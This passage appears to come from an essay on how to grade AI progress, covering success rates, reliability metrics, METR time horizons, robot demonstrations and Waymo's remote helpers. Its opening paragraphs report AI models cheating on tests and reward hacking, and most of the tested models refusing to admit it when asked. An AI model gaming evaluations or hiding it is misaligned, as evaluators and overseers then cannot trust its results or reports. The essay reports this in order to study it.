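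The strictest instructions to the models listed the forbidden behaviours and threatened automatic failure. They reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating. Instructions may also encourage cheating. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), 33% of agents cheated in the first round under the rule that anything passing the visible tests would be accepted.

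Graders can't rely on a model to admit cheating. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute caught all five models it tested cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and that most of them wouldn't admit it when asked. Reading the logs is better but can miss cases. NIST, the US standards agency, searched old logs for cheating, and people confirmed every successful cheat it reported, but NIST warned that its search tool might have missed others.

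In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) says that human inspectors and AI judges may both be unreliable at spotting when an agent takes a shortcut. This is also a concern for checklists, since AI models graded one in 2026. Efroni plants shortcuts in the tasks so that a program can detect their use. This should give a reliable count of how often agents take the planted shortcuts, but agents might still find others.

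### What reduces disagreement

An independent judge removes the most obvious source of bias, and it's best to choose one before there is a result to argue about. Alexander and Vitor chose Gwern in advance, but only to settle disagreements between them. Chen, who became the main grader, was a volunteer who later couldn't be reached. A judge may also be only partly independent. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, although Faisal reports that it pays for its public ones itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

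The 12-point gap between Armstrong's two groups of volunteers suggests that independent judges need criteria too. The terms of the image bet could have defined a red ball as one that most people call red without having seen the prompt. "Fully replaced" could have been defined as "found in fewer than 1% of the computers sold that year". Graders can decide in advance whether to grade a prediction with several parts as a whole or part by part. They can also check how strict they are by including some cases where the right grade is already known, like the 47 human changes.

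Precise items are easier to train for, which was Marcus's complaint about the five prompts. One compromise is to publish the grading rules but keep the prompts secret until the test.

Graders will still disagree sometimes, so it helps to publish their votes, as Surge did for Imagen. Imagen's score depended on the voting rule. If all ten graders had to approve a picture, it would score 0/5, because one of them didn't think the best cat picture looked like an oil painting. It would score 1/5 under a simple majority, and 2/5 if a tie counted as a pass. Alexander, grading alone, gave it 3/5 and declared that he had won.

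## From one success to a success rate

In Scott Alexander's bet, an AI passed a prompt if at least one of its ten pictures was right, so a pass doesn't show how many of the others were right. Similarly, most yeses on a checklist mean that somebody has seen the system do the task, but they don't record how many tries it took.

The missing number is the *success rate*, the share of attempts that succeed under stated conditions. Call it p, and assume for now that attempts are independent, so that the result of one tells us nothing about the next. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. This gives two formulas:

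- The chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k.
- The chance of success in all k tries is p^k.

AI researchers call these pass@k and pass^k. If an image generator gets 7% of its pictures right, the chance that all ten pictures for a prompt are wrong is 0.93^10, or about 48%, so it passes the prompt about 52% of the time. To win the bet, it must pass at least three of five prompts. The chances of passing exactly three, four and five are 32%, 17% and 4%, so it wins about 53% of the time, although 93% of its pictures are wrong.

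| Success rate per try | At least one success in ten | Wins under the bet's rule | Ten successes out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 0.8% | Almost never |
| 7% | 52% | 53% | Almost never |
| 20% | 89% | 99% | Almost never |
| 50% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 90% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 35% |
| 99% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 90% |

The bet's rule barely distinguishes a system that is right 20% of the time from one that is right 99% of the time. Requiring ten successes out of ten separates 90% from 99% quite well, but it fails nearly every system below 90%, including some that many people would find useful. A checklist has to limit the number of tries under any rule, because any system with a success rate above zero will eventually succeed. At a rate of 1%, 299 tries give a 95% chance of at least one success.

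### What a few tries can show

We usually have to estimate p from a handful of attempts. Suppose a robot folds three shirts out of three. A robot with a true success rate of 37% would do this about 5% of the time, since 0.37³ is about 0.05. By the usual 95% standard, three successes out of three rule out only rates below about 37%. Ten out of ten rule out rates below 74%, and a hundred out of a hundred rule out rates below 97%.

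A system with failure rate f gets through n tries without a failure with probability (1 − f)^n. When n is large, setting this equal to 5% and solving for f gives about 3/n, so after 300 flawless tries the failure rate could still be 1%.

Testing alone becomes impractical when failures are very rare. US aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. To support that figure by testing, engineers would need roughly three billion hours without such an error, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft.

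The same arithmetic applies to failures. Gary Marcus reported that GPT-4o failed four times in a row to draw his five characters on a stage. A model that drew them correctly 53% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of failing four times in a row. Four failures are therefore good evidence that the model isn't dependable on that prompt, but weak evidence that it can't draw the scene.

All of this assumes that we see every attempt. Someone making a video can keep trying and publish only the best part. A robot that succeeds half the time has a 79% chance of producing three successes in a row somewhere in twenty tries, and a video of those three would look flawless. The number of successes in a demonstration means little unless the developer also gives the number of attempts, including any made before filming began.

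### Why attempts are rarely independent

The formulas also assume that every attempt has the same chance of success, but some tasks are easier than others. Two agents can both succeed on 60% of attempts across a set of tasks even if one always succeeds on six tasks out of ten and always fails on the rest, while the other has a 60% chance on every task.

If we give each agent ten tries at every task, the first still completes 60% of them, while the second completes nearly all of them at least once. If we require ten successes out of ten, the first agent still passes 60% of the tasks, but the second passes only 0.6%. Real systems usually fall somewhere between the two, so if we put an average success rate into the formulas, we will tend to overestimate how much retrying helps and underestimate how many tasks a system can do every time.

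METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports results for an agent running on GPT-5 on software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If every run had a 50% chance of success, all six runs would be expected to succeed on only one task in 64.

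We can estimate how this affects repeated attempts by treating each attempt at a task in the mixed third as a coin flip. In six tries, GPT-5 would then succeed at least once on about 66% of the tasks, compared with 98% under the formula with p = 0.5. It would succeed all six times on about 34% of them, compared with 1.6% under the formula.

Attempts can also fail together because they share a cause. If a payment service goes down, every agent that uses it fails at once, and a misunderstanding built into a model affects all its copies. A thousand runs in one afternoon may therefore provide much less information than a thousand runs spread over a year. People who retry also tend to change the prompt after a failure, so their second attempt isn't a repeat of the first.

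As with the two taxis, a company could rely on the first 60% agent for the six tasks it always completes, but would have to check all of the second agent's work.

### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tried to measure such differences. They are computer scientists at Princeton, and they borrowed from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers have long treated reliability as several properties instead of one. They propose twelve measures in four groups, each scored from 0 to 1, with higher scores being better:

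| Group | Measure | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| | Types of action | How similar the mix of actions is from run to run |
| | Order of actions | How similar the sequence of actions is from run to run |
| | Resources | How little the cost, time and number of calls vary between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools time out or return errors, divided by normal accuracy |
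| | Environment | The same ratio when data formats or tool names change |
| | Prompt | The same ratio when the instructions have different wording but the same meaning |
| Predictability | Calibration | How closely the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate |
| | Discrimination | How often the agent is more confident about a success than about a failure |
| | Brier score | 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and result |
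| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks on which the agent breaks no rules |
| | Harm | How mild the consequences are when it does break one |

If an agent succeeds on a share p of its runs at a task, its outcome consistency for that task is (2p − 1)². An agent that should always approve a refund request, but approves it in three runs out of five, scores 0.04. Five successes out of five score 1, and so do five failures, because the measure is meant to be separate from ability. Readers therefore need the agent's accuracy to interpret the score.

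The predictability measures also need to be read together. Two agents could each get 70% of their answers right. One reports 70% confidence in every answer, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the mistakes. The other reports 95% confidence when it is right and 30% when it is wrong. Their Brier scores, scaled so that 1 is perfect, are 0.79 and 0.97. A company could accept the second agent's confident answers and send the rest to a person.

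The safety measures cover differences that accuracy doesn't measure. Rabanser and colleagues describe two imaginary file-management agents that both complete 80% of their tasks, so both would get a yes on a checklist with a 75% cut-off. When the first agent fails, it misnames a folder or misplaces a file, which takes seconds to correct. The second has twice permanently deleted shared documents and once overwrote a configuration file that engineers needed hours to rebuild.

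The overall score excludes safety and averages only the other three groups, because an average could hide rare disasters. An agent that behaved safely on 99% of tasks and did something catastrophic on the remaining 1% would have a safety score of 0.99 under the paper's formula.

#### How far reliability lagged

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks. The models were released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The oldest included GPT-4 Turbo, and the newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as browsing the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent can change bookings and issue refunds. Rabanser's team used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because another team had found errors in the other 24.

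Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also tried five rewordings of each task, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed the format of the data. After each task they asked the agent how confident it was, and they used a language model to check the records for broken rules.

Accuracy rose substantially over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again, even though the researchers had turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' choice of words wherever the settings allowed. The agents tended to use the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, and how much computing they used varied a lot. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more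 ways of solving a problem.

Newer models broke fewer rules, and their stated confidence matched their success rates more closely. On GAIA, however, they were no better at telling their successes from their failures, and some of the newest were worse. Most agents coped well when a tool failed, but surprisingly, several still had trouble when the researchers merely reworded the request.

I put less weight on the overall score than on these separate findings. Most models were already close to the maximum on two of the three robustness measures, so that part of the score had little room to rise. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of measures is subjective, and that they tested only two benchmarks with one set of tools for each. The same models might give different results in a different set-up.

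They also answer the objection that reliability is the same as ability, since an agent that is always right is also perfectly consistent. That holds at 100% accuracy, but current agents are well short of that on realistic tasks, and two agents with the same lower accuracy can fail in very different ways. Another objection is that consistency isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would score well on consistency but be of little use, so they suggest that users drop the measures that don't suit their purpose.

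### Time horizons at two success rates

A checklist could also fix the success rate and report how hard a task can be before the system falls below it. METR does this with *time horizons*. It estimates how long each of its software tasks takes a human expert, has an agent attempt them all, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%, and the 80% horizon is defined the same way. Both measure human working time, and the agent is usually several times faster on the tasks it completes.

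METR's estimates show how much the required success rate matters:

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 37 seconds |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 10 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 32 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 70 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | March 2026 | 5.8 hours | 90 minutes |
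| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | Probably at least 16 hours | 3.1 hours |

Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% success rate on tasks that take people about two working days, but it reached 80% only on tasks that take them about three hours. These task lengths are its 50% and 80% horizons. The choice of success rate can change how models rank. Claude Opus 4.6 has twice the 50% horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro but a shorter 80% horizon, though the estimates are uncertain enough that this reversal could be noise.

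METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result. Extending the existing curve gives a rough estimate. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon is about twelve hours at 50% success and about a tenth of that at 80%. If the curve kept its shape, the 99% horizon would be about 19 seconds, more than two thousand times shorter than the 50% horizon. The real figure could be very different from this extrapolation, but it shows why "about twelve hours" shouldn't be read as "anything up to twelve hours".

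The longest horizons are also the least certain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The interval is wide partly because the suite has few very long tasks; only 31 of its 228 tasks take people eight hours or more (METR, 2026). METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one mistake in the statistical model reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

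The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in them as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. But the rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

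A tenfold increase in time horizon doesn't always mean the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

METR has since made the suite harder. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one of these, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful.

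Horizons also seem much shorter in everyday work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) on the company's own agents. The agents completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running finished models). A single success rate for "AI research" would hide this difference.

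Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared OpenAI's and Google's internal data with horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizon for the best models in September was 26.7 hours, while the internal horizons were about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, which are ratios of 133 and 177. When Naam compared the same models on both sides, the ratios fell to 33 and 41.

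Some of the gap may come from the tasks themselves, since real assignments are often vague and a few may be impossible. If 15% were impossible, an agent would need to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, and if more than 20% were impossible, no agent could reach 80%. But employers have to deal with vague assignments too, so the lower figures may be more relevant to them.

### When one success is enough

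A low success rate matters much less if people can easily recognise a right answer and the wrong ones do no harm. Mathematical proofs in a formal language such as Lean come close to meeting both conditions, because a program checks every step.

Suppose a model proves a certain theorem in 1% of its attempts, and each attempt costs $2. On average it needs 100 attempts, so a proof costs about $200. If the theorem is worth more than that, the 99% failure rate hardly matters. The checker rejects the bad proofs, and once it has accepted a good one, nobody needs to prove the theorem again. One success is therefore enough to grade the item "prove this theorem" as a plain yes.

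This depends on the checker being much better than the model. Suppose the checker wrongly accepted 1% of bad proofs. If 10,000 attempts produced 100 good proofs and 9,900 bad ones, the checker would accept about 99 of the bad ones. About half of the accepted proofs would then be wrong. If it wrongly accepted only one bad proof in 100,000, about 99.9% of the accepted proofs would be right. A formal proof checker should do at least this well. But it checks only the statement it is given, so a person still has to check that the formal statement matches the intended theorem.

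Software tests are less reliable than proof checkers. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests, so one pass in many tries is much less convincing for code than for a formal proof.

If a person has to do the checking, the success rate matters again. At a rate of 10%, they have to read ten drafts on average to find a good one. At six minutes per draft this takes an hour, which saves time if the task would otherwise take a week but not if it would take 40 minutes.

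Automatic checks also help during training. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and is rewarded for success, has driven progress in coding and mathematics because a program can check the answers. AI therefore tends to improve quickly on these tasks, which are also the ones where a low success rate is easiest to tolerate.

With payments, trying again doesn't help, because the money has already gone to the wrong person or the customer has already been refused. On τ-bench, incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model that Rabanser and colleagues tested. An agent that handles 1,000 refunds a day and gets 99% of them right makes about ten mistakes a day, and its chance of a day without any is about 1 in 23,000.

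To have a 95% chance of a day without a mistake, the agent could average no more than one mistake in about 19,500 refunds. By the 3/n rule, the company would need nearly 60,000 test refunds without a mistake to be reasonably confident of that rate, so one successful demonstration, or even a hundred, would be far too little evidence.

The company can make the task more like the proof by checking each refund before paying it. A simple program can compare the amount with the original fare, and a supervisor can approve anything above $500. A checklist should therefore have separate items for "issues refunds" and "drafts refunds for approval", because they need very different success rates.

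## From a prepared setting to the open world

A success rate describes a system's performance only under the conditions of the test. Suppose a robot clears a laboratory table that always holds the same four plastic cups, and succeeds on 99 tries out of 100. That is an achievement, but we can infer little from it about how the robot would do in a kitchen where one cup is thin glass, another is half full of coffee and a toddler is reaching for a third. The kitchen is part of the *open world*, meaning ordinary conditions of use that nobody has arranged to suit the system.

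Developers can prepare a demonstration without faking anything. They can choose the objects, clear the floor, map the streets, publish only the best take and keep a person ready to step in. In 2019 a major US car manufacturer and a humanoid robot company filmed a robot getting out of a van and taking a package to a front step. Rodney Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, points out that the pavement was wide and open, with one electric scooter lying on it, and that the robot had only three steps to climb. A courier may have to climb an outside staircase to a dark porch and work out how to open a delivery bin they have never seen.

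Brooks (2026) writes in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that humanoid robots that somersault and bounce off walls have practised for exactly those floors and walls. Their makers also publish videos of robots handling objects unaided, but he says that in every in-person demonstration of this, a person was operating the robot remotely.

Such demonstrations can be enough evidence for an item about whether something can happen at all. They are much weaker evidence for "can deliver packages", because most readers will assume that this includes deliveries to their own street.

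### Older warnings

Hubert Dreyfus called one version of this mistake the *first-step fallacy*, a term he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. Mitchell (2021) quotes his definition in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*. The fallacy is to assume that AI research has been moving along a continuum towards real intelligence from the start, so that any improvement, however trivial, counts as progress. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

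A robot that can clear four plastic cups from a table may still lack abilities that the cups didn't test but that clearing any table would require, such as noticing that a glass is about to tip over. The grade "partly" makes it easy to assume that the robot only needs more of the abilities it already has.

The fallacy is in the inference, so pointing it out doesn't show that progress will stop. Dreyfus was also poor at predicting the next obstacle. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), Seymour Papert mocked him for arguing that a computer-controlled arm couldn't reasonably be expected to move fast enough for ping-pong. By 2024, Google DeepMind's table tennis robot was beating beginners.

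Names can mislead too. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, criticised researchers for giving parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND", which he called *wishful mnemonics*. Mitchell quotes his suggestion to call the same code "G0034" and see whether anybody could still be persuaded that it understood something. She found the same habit in benchmark names. When programs outscored people on tests with names like "General Language Understanding Evaluation", headlines announced that computers understood language better than humans, although the tests covered only a narrow part of that ability.

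McDermott's remedy also works on a checklist. A "household robot" sounds like it could do the dishes. Calling it "R17, which moves four plastic cups from a clear table to a tray" makes it obvious how much is missing.

Brooks himself warns against confusing *performance* with *competence*, by which he means inferring a broader ability from one good performance. (Psychologists use the same words to argue that a poor performance can hide an ability.) In *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (MIT Technology Review, 2017), he imagines a person who says that a photo shows people playing Frisbee in a park. We can assume that this person also knows roughly how far a Frisbee flies, whether it's edible and whether a three-month-old baby can play. A program that produced the same caption in 2017 knew none of this. Brooks had made the same point in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates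 Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (2015) about a program that could label a picture of a baby but couldn't have told a robot where to reach to pick the baby up.

His examples have aged badly, since a current chatbot that accepts images can easily answer the Frisbee questions, but his warning has held up better. He warned that we can't infer the second ability from the first in a machine as we would in a person, so we have to test both.

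Mitchell explains that physical tasks are especially deceptive because people are barely aware of how they see, balance and grasp. These tasks therefore seem easy, while chess seems hard because it takes conscious effort. For machines, the reverse has often been true. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng suggested that AI could probably automate, now or soon, any mental task that takes a person less than a second. A person can see in less than a second that a towel on the floor might be slippery, but ten years later Brooks still listed towels among the hazards that humanoid robots could not handle.

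### Three dates for the same robot

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published *My Dated Predictions*, a long list of forecasts about self-driving cars, robotics, AI and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. Brooks (2018) explains that people tend to underestimate how long a technology takes to be adopted after a proof of concept, so he gave some abilities separate dates for a laboratory demonstration and for a product. He marked most of the dates "NET", for "no earlier than".

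| Ability | Laboratory demonstration | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Get around almost any US home, with its steps, clutter and narrow gaps | NET 2026 | Expensive product NET 2030, affordable product NET 2035 |
| Carry a package from a vehicle to just inside the front door | NET 2025 | NET 2028 |
| Hold conversations with long-term context and no obvious repeated patterns | NET 2023 | 2025 |

If a checklist item is only "a robot can get around a home," the grader has to choose one of these three stages, and the date the item counts as achieved could differ by nine years depending on the choice.

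In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, a post from August 2026, Brooks explains why he expects long gaps. He thinks that a new research idea takes ten to twenty years to become a solid demonstration, and that software then typically needs twenty years or more to spread. He expects hardware to take longer because somebody has to build every unit and organise supplies and customer support. He first heard a talk about a car driving itself on a motorway near Munich in 1987, and first rode in a forerunner of today's driverless taxis in 2012.

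A "no earlier than" prediction fails only if the event happens before the predicted date, so Brooks gets no formal penalty if the home robot arrives in 2060. He admits he was too optimistic about several items, including the conversational agent, and he now thinks both product dates for the home robot may also prove too optimistic because nobody has given the laboratory demonstration yet. He wrote in July 2026 that the "homes" in videos of humanoid robots are film sets with wide walkways and no people. He has some authority on this because a company he co-founded has put 55 million cleaning robots into real homes.

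Brooks's grading of this item is still debatable, and a different grader might have given "partly". In January he refused to count small four-legged robots, saying that they flail their legs, are unsafe around children and can only scramble about. Those are real drawbacks for a buyer, but the item requires only a robot that can navigate a home. Brooks himself says that four-legged robots are much better at this than humanoids, although they slip and can't open doors.

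### "Hemming and hawing"

In 2025 Brooks added a new label to his scorecard, *hemming and hawing*, for cases where something seems to have happened much earlier than he predicted, but companies haven't delivered what they promised. Flying cars are his clearest example. In 2018 the term meant a vehicle that could both drive on roads and fly. Companies now use it for electric helicopters with several rotors, some of which have no wheels. If one of these went on sale, the item "a flying car can be purchased" would look finished, even though the vehicle couldn't be driven on a road.

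Driverless taxis are a harder case. In 2018 Brooks predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. In January 2025 he acknowledged that Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this". He kept the 2032 date because people were helping the cars.

By July 2026 he counted three groups of helpers. Passengers can call customer support from inside the car. Remote staff can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light or to turn left instead of right. Gig workers find jobs through an app called Honk, which pays them around $20 for minor fixes such as closing a door a passenger left open.

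These groups matter for different items. Only the remote staff help with driving. Shutting a door is part of running a taxi service, and a human taxi driver would do it, but it isn't driving. A grader could reasonably say both that the cars drive almost entirely by themselves and that the taxi service still needs a fair number of people.

In November 2025, a delivery truck was parked outside Brooks's house on a steep San Francisco street, with a nine-foot load sticking out past its side. An empty Waymo tried to squeeze past, and Brooks walked straight at it until it backed up. It tried twice more, then turned round in two stages with a pause in between. Brooks inferred from this that a remote worker had told it where to go. He thinks any human driver would have understood the situation and turned round at once.

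### The power cut in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025 a power cut across large parts of San Francisco left traffic lights dark. Drivers there have to treat a junction without working lights as if it had a stop sign at every entrance. Many Waymos stopped and waited instead, and at some junctions there were enough of them to block traffic.

Brooks quotes Waymo's explanation that its cars are designed to handle a dark signal as people do, but sometimes request a "confirmation check" from a remote worker first. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the power cut produced so many requests at once that some cars waited too long for an answer. Waymo paused the service, had the cars park and promised an update that would let them handle power cuts more decisively.

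Waymo didn't say how many times a car got stuck, so the figure of 7,000 doesn't give a success rate. The backlog is an example of failures that share a cause. On a normal day, a small team can help a large fleet because few cars need help at the same moment. Brooks guessed that about 1,000 Waymos were on the road. If all of them had needed help at once, a team of 70 would have had about 14 cars per person.

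Brooks reads the episode as evidence that the company launched with a feature left over from testing and too few people to support it. Waymo says it introduced the checks out of caution when the service was small. The accounts agree on most of the facts. In both, the cars depended on people in a way that passengers didn't notice until conditions changed across a whole city.

### How much help the cars get

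Waymo says in *Advice, not control* (2026) that its remote workers answer questions that a car sends, and that the car can reject their advice. It says they don't drive the cars or watch them continuously. About 70 workers were on duty at any time in February 2026, for 3,000 cars that drove over four million miles and gave over 400,000 rides a week.

Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, or about 1.8 minutes per ride, including time spent waiting for requests. Brooks reported in January that a human is believed to give these taxis instructions every few miles. If that meant every four miles, the staff would have to handle a million requests a week, averaging about 42 seconds each with no breaks. That is just about possible if most requests are quick confirmations, but requests that took several minutes would have to be much rarer.

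Other companies are less open. Senator Edward Markey asked seven operators about their remote staff, and a report his office published in March found large differences in the workers' qualifications, their response times and the use of staff overseas (Senator Markey's office, 2026). Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Waymo was the only company with remote workers abroad, about half of them in the Philippines. The distinction between advising a car and controlling it is also not always clear. Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* reports that one team, based in the United States, could move a stopped car.

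In *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, Brooks expects the rate of human intervention to decide whether driverless taxis make money. That rate would also be the most useful number for grading them. The 1.8 minutes per ride is an upper limit on remote help, and it doesn't show how often a ride would have failed without that help.

### What the safety record shows

On its safety page, Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares their crashes, regardless of who was at fault, with those expected from average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The cars had 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, which works out at about 3 instead of 58. They had 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury, or about 183 instead of 1,024.

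The improvement varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. The smaller reduction would make sense if many of the remaining rear-end crashes were other drivers hitting a Waymo, although the figures don't show who hit whom.

These are the company's own figures, but they rest on crash reports that the US government requires, and Waymo publishes the report numbers so that other researchers can repeat the analysis. Human drivers leave many crashes unreported. Waymo corrects for this in the any-injury comparison but not in the serious-injury comparison, which may therefore make human drivers look safer than they are. An earlier peer-reviewed study of 56 million miles, described in eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries.

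The comparison's human benchmarks leave out freeways, so the 95% is a result for city streets. Brooks notes that Waymo pulled back from freeway driving in May 2026 after several safety incidents.

Waymo's safety record doesn't refute Brooks, because he is asking whether the cars are independent, not whether they are safe. It does refute the view that the service is only a show. Remote workers don't watch the cars continuously and respond only when a car requests help, so they can't be preventing most of these crashes. The software must account for nearly all the avoided collisions. But "without a human driver" here means that no human was driving from inside the car, which doesn't rule out remote advice. A car that stops and requests help can have an excellent safety record while blocking a junction.

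### Fifty cities

Brooks defines "driverless" more loosely for another prediction, that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. In July 2026 he agreed to count services with remote helpers, as long as nobody sits in a front seat to take over. To his credit, this makes his prediction easier to disprove, but the same taxis count as driverless for one prediction and not for another.

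He then declared, 18 months early, that the prediction was correct. Waymo was in five cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, and he couldn't see it growing fivefold in 2027.

Calling the outcome in July was a bit hasty. By 2 September the service was open to the public in 14 cities, as Compton (2026) reports in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. If Waymo keeps adding cities at the pace of the eight months to September, it will have about 32 by the end of 2027, and Brooks will be right. If the number of cities instead keeps growing by the same percentage, it will pass 50 around July 2027. Linear growth seems more likely to me for a business that has to build cars and depots, but it wasn't certain.

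One of the new cities is Denver, where heavy snow is common. In January Brooks had written that Waymo had made no promises about such places. Opening there in September doesn't show how well the cars drive in a blizzard.

The number of cities is also a crude measure, since a service can cover one neighbourhood or a whole metropolitan area. In October, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles within a week across Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area, according to *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026). This expansion would not change a count of cities that already included all five.

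### The textbook's physical tasks today

Russell and Norvig's two driving items, Victorville and Cairo, now look well chosen. Phoenix, which like Victorville is a desert city with wide roads, accounts for 92 million of Waymo's driverless miles, so driving in Victorville now seems achievable. But all five areas in the safety data are in the United States, and a good record there is only weak evidence about Cairo, where people drive differently.

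Robots have less to show in other places. These are some recent results, with the setting of each:

| Task | Result | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Table tennis | Google DeepMind's robot beat all the beginners and none of the highly skilled players in 2024 | A standard table and ball, with one opponent |
| City driving | 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers | Five US areas, with remote advice on request |
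| Picking and packing car parts | 96% success for a humanoid robot in November 2026 | Mercedes-Benz production lines, as a proof of concept |
| Ten tasks for a humanoid body | 61 successes in 100 attempts, also in November 2026 | A computer simulation |

The Mercedes-Benz result comes from Google DeepMind's announcement of its *Gemini Robotics 2.5* model. In January Brooks had complained that humanoid robots hadn't demonstrated any practical work, and packing parts on a real production line surely counts as practical. A factory also makes the work easier for a robot, because the same parts keep arriving and the people nearby know what the robot is for. If the 96% is a rate per part, the robot will fail on about 40 of every 1,000 parts, so somebody has to be there to deal with them.

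The simulated test comes from *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Its result is impressive in a different way, because a general-purpose model, GPT-6.2 Astra, got the best score. That counts against Brooks's 2017 claim that AI systems are "incredibly narrow". But a simulated robot can fall repeatedly without breaking anything, and it doesn't have to deal with the worn joints and dirty cameras of a real one.

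Laundry is harder to prepare for than car parts because most car parts keep their shape, while a shirt changes shape every time somebody drops it. A robot that folds a stack of identical towels may be unable to handle a basket that contains an inside-out jumper and a single sock. Handling such a mix depends heavily on the robot's hands. Brooks predicts that the dexterity of deployed robots will still be "pathetic" next to a person's in 2036, though he allows that it may improve a great deal before then. Suction grippers have already become much better at picking objects from jumbled piles, which helps in a warehouse but isn't much use for turning a sleeve the right way out.

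Groceries bought on the Web still have to be brought into the house. Brooks says that the food delivery robots on some streets need at least three people per delivery: one to load the food, the customer to take it out, and a remote operator to stand by in case of trouble while the robot carries it. He had hoped to see a laboratory demonstration of the last ten yards of a delivery by now, but in July he said there hadn't been a plausible one.

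### Freelance work

Office work has prepared settings too. A test question usually includes everything needed to answer it, in a format the model can read, but a client may send a vague brief and a folder of drawings and expect a finished video or a building plan.

The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI published in October 2025, tried to test AI agents in conditions closer to the open world. Its 240 projects came from real freelance work in fields such as architecture, video and product design, and human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept what the agent produced. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or about six, even though models were already getting high marks on many academic tests.

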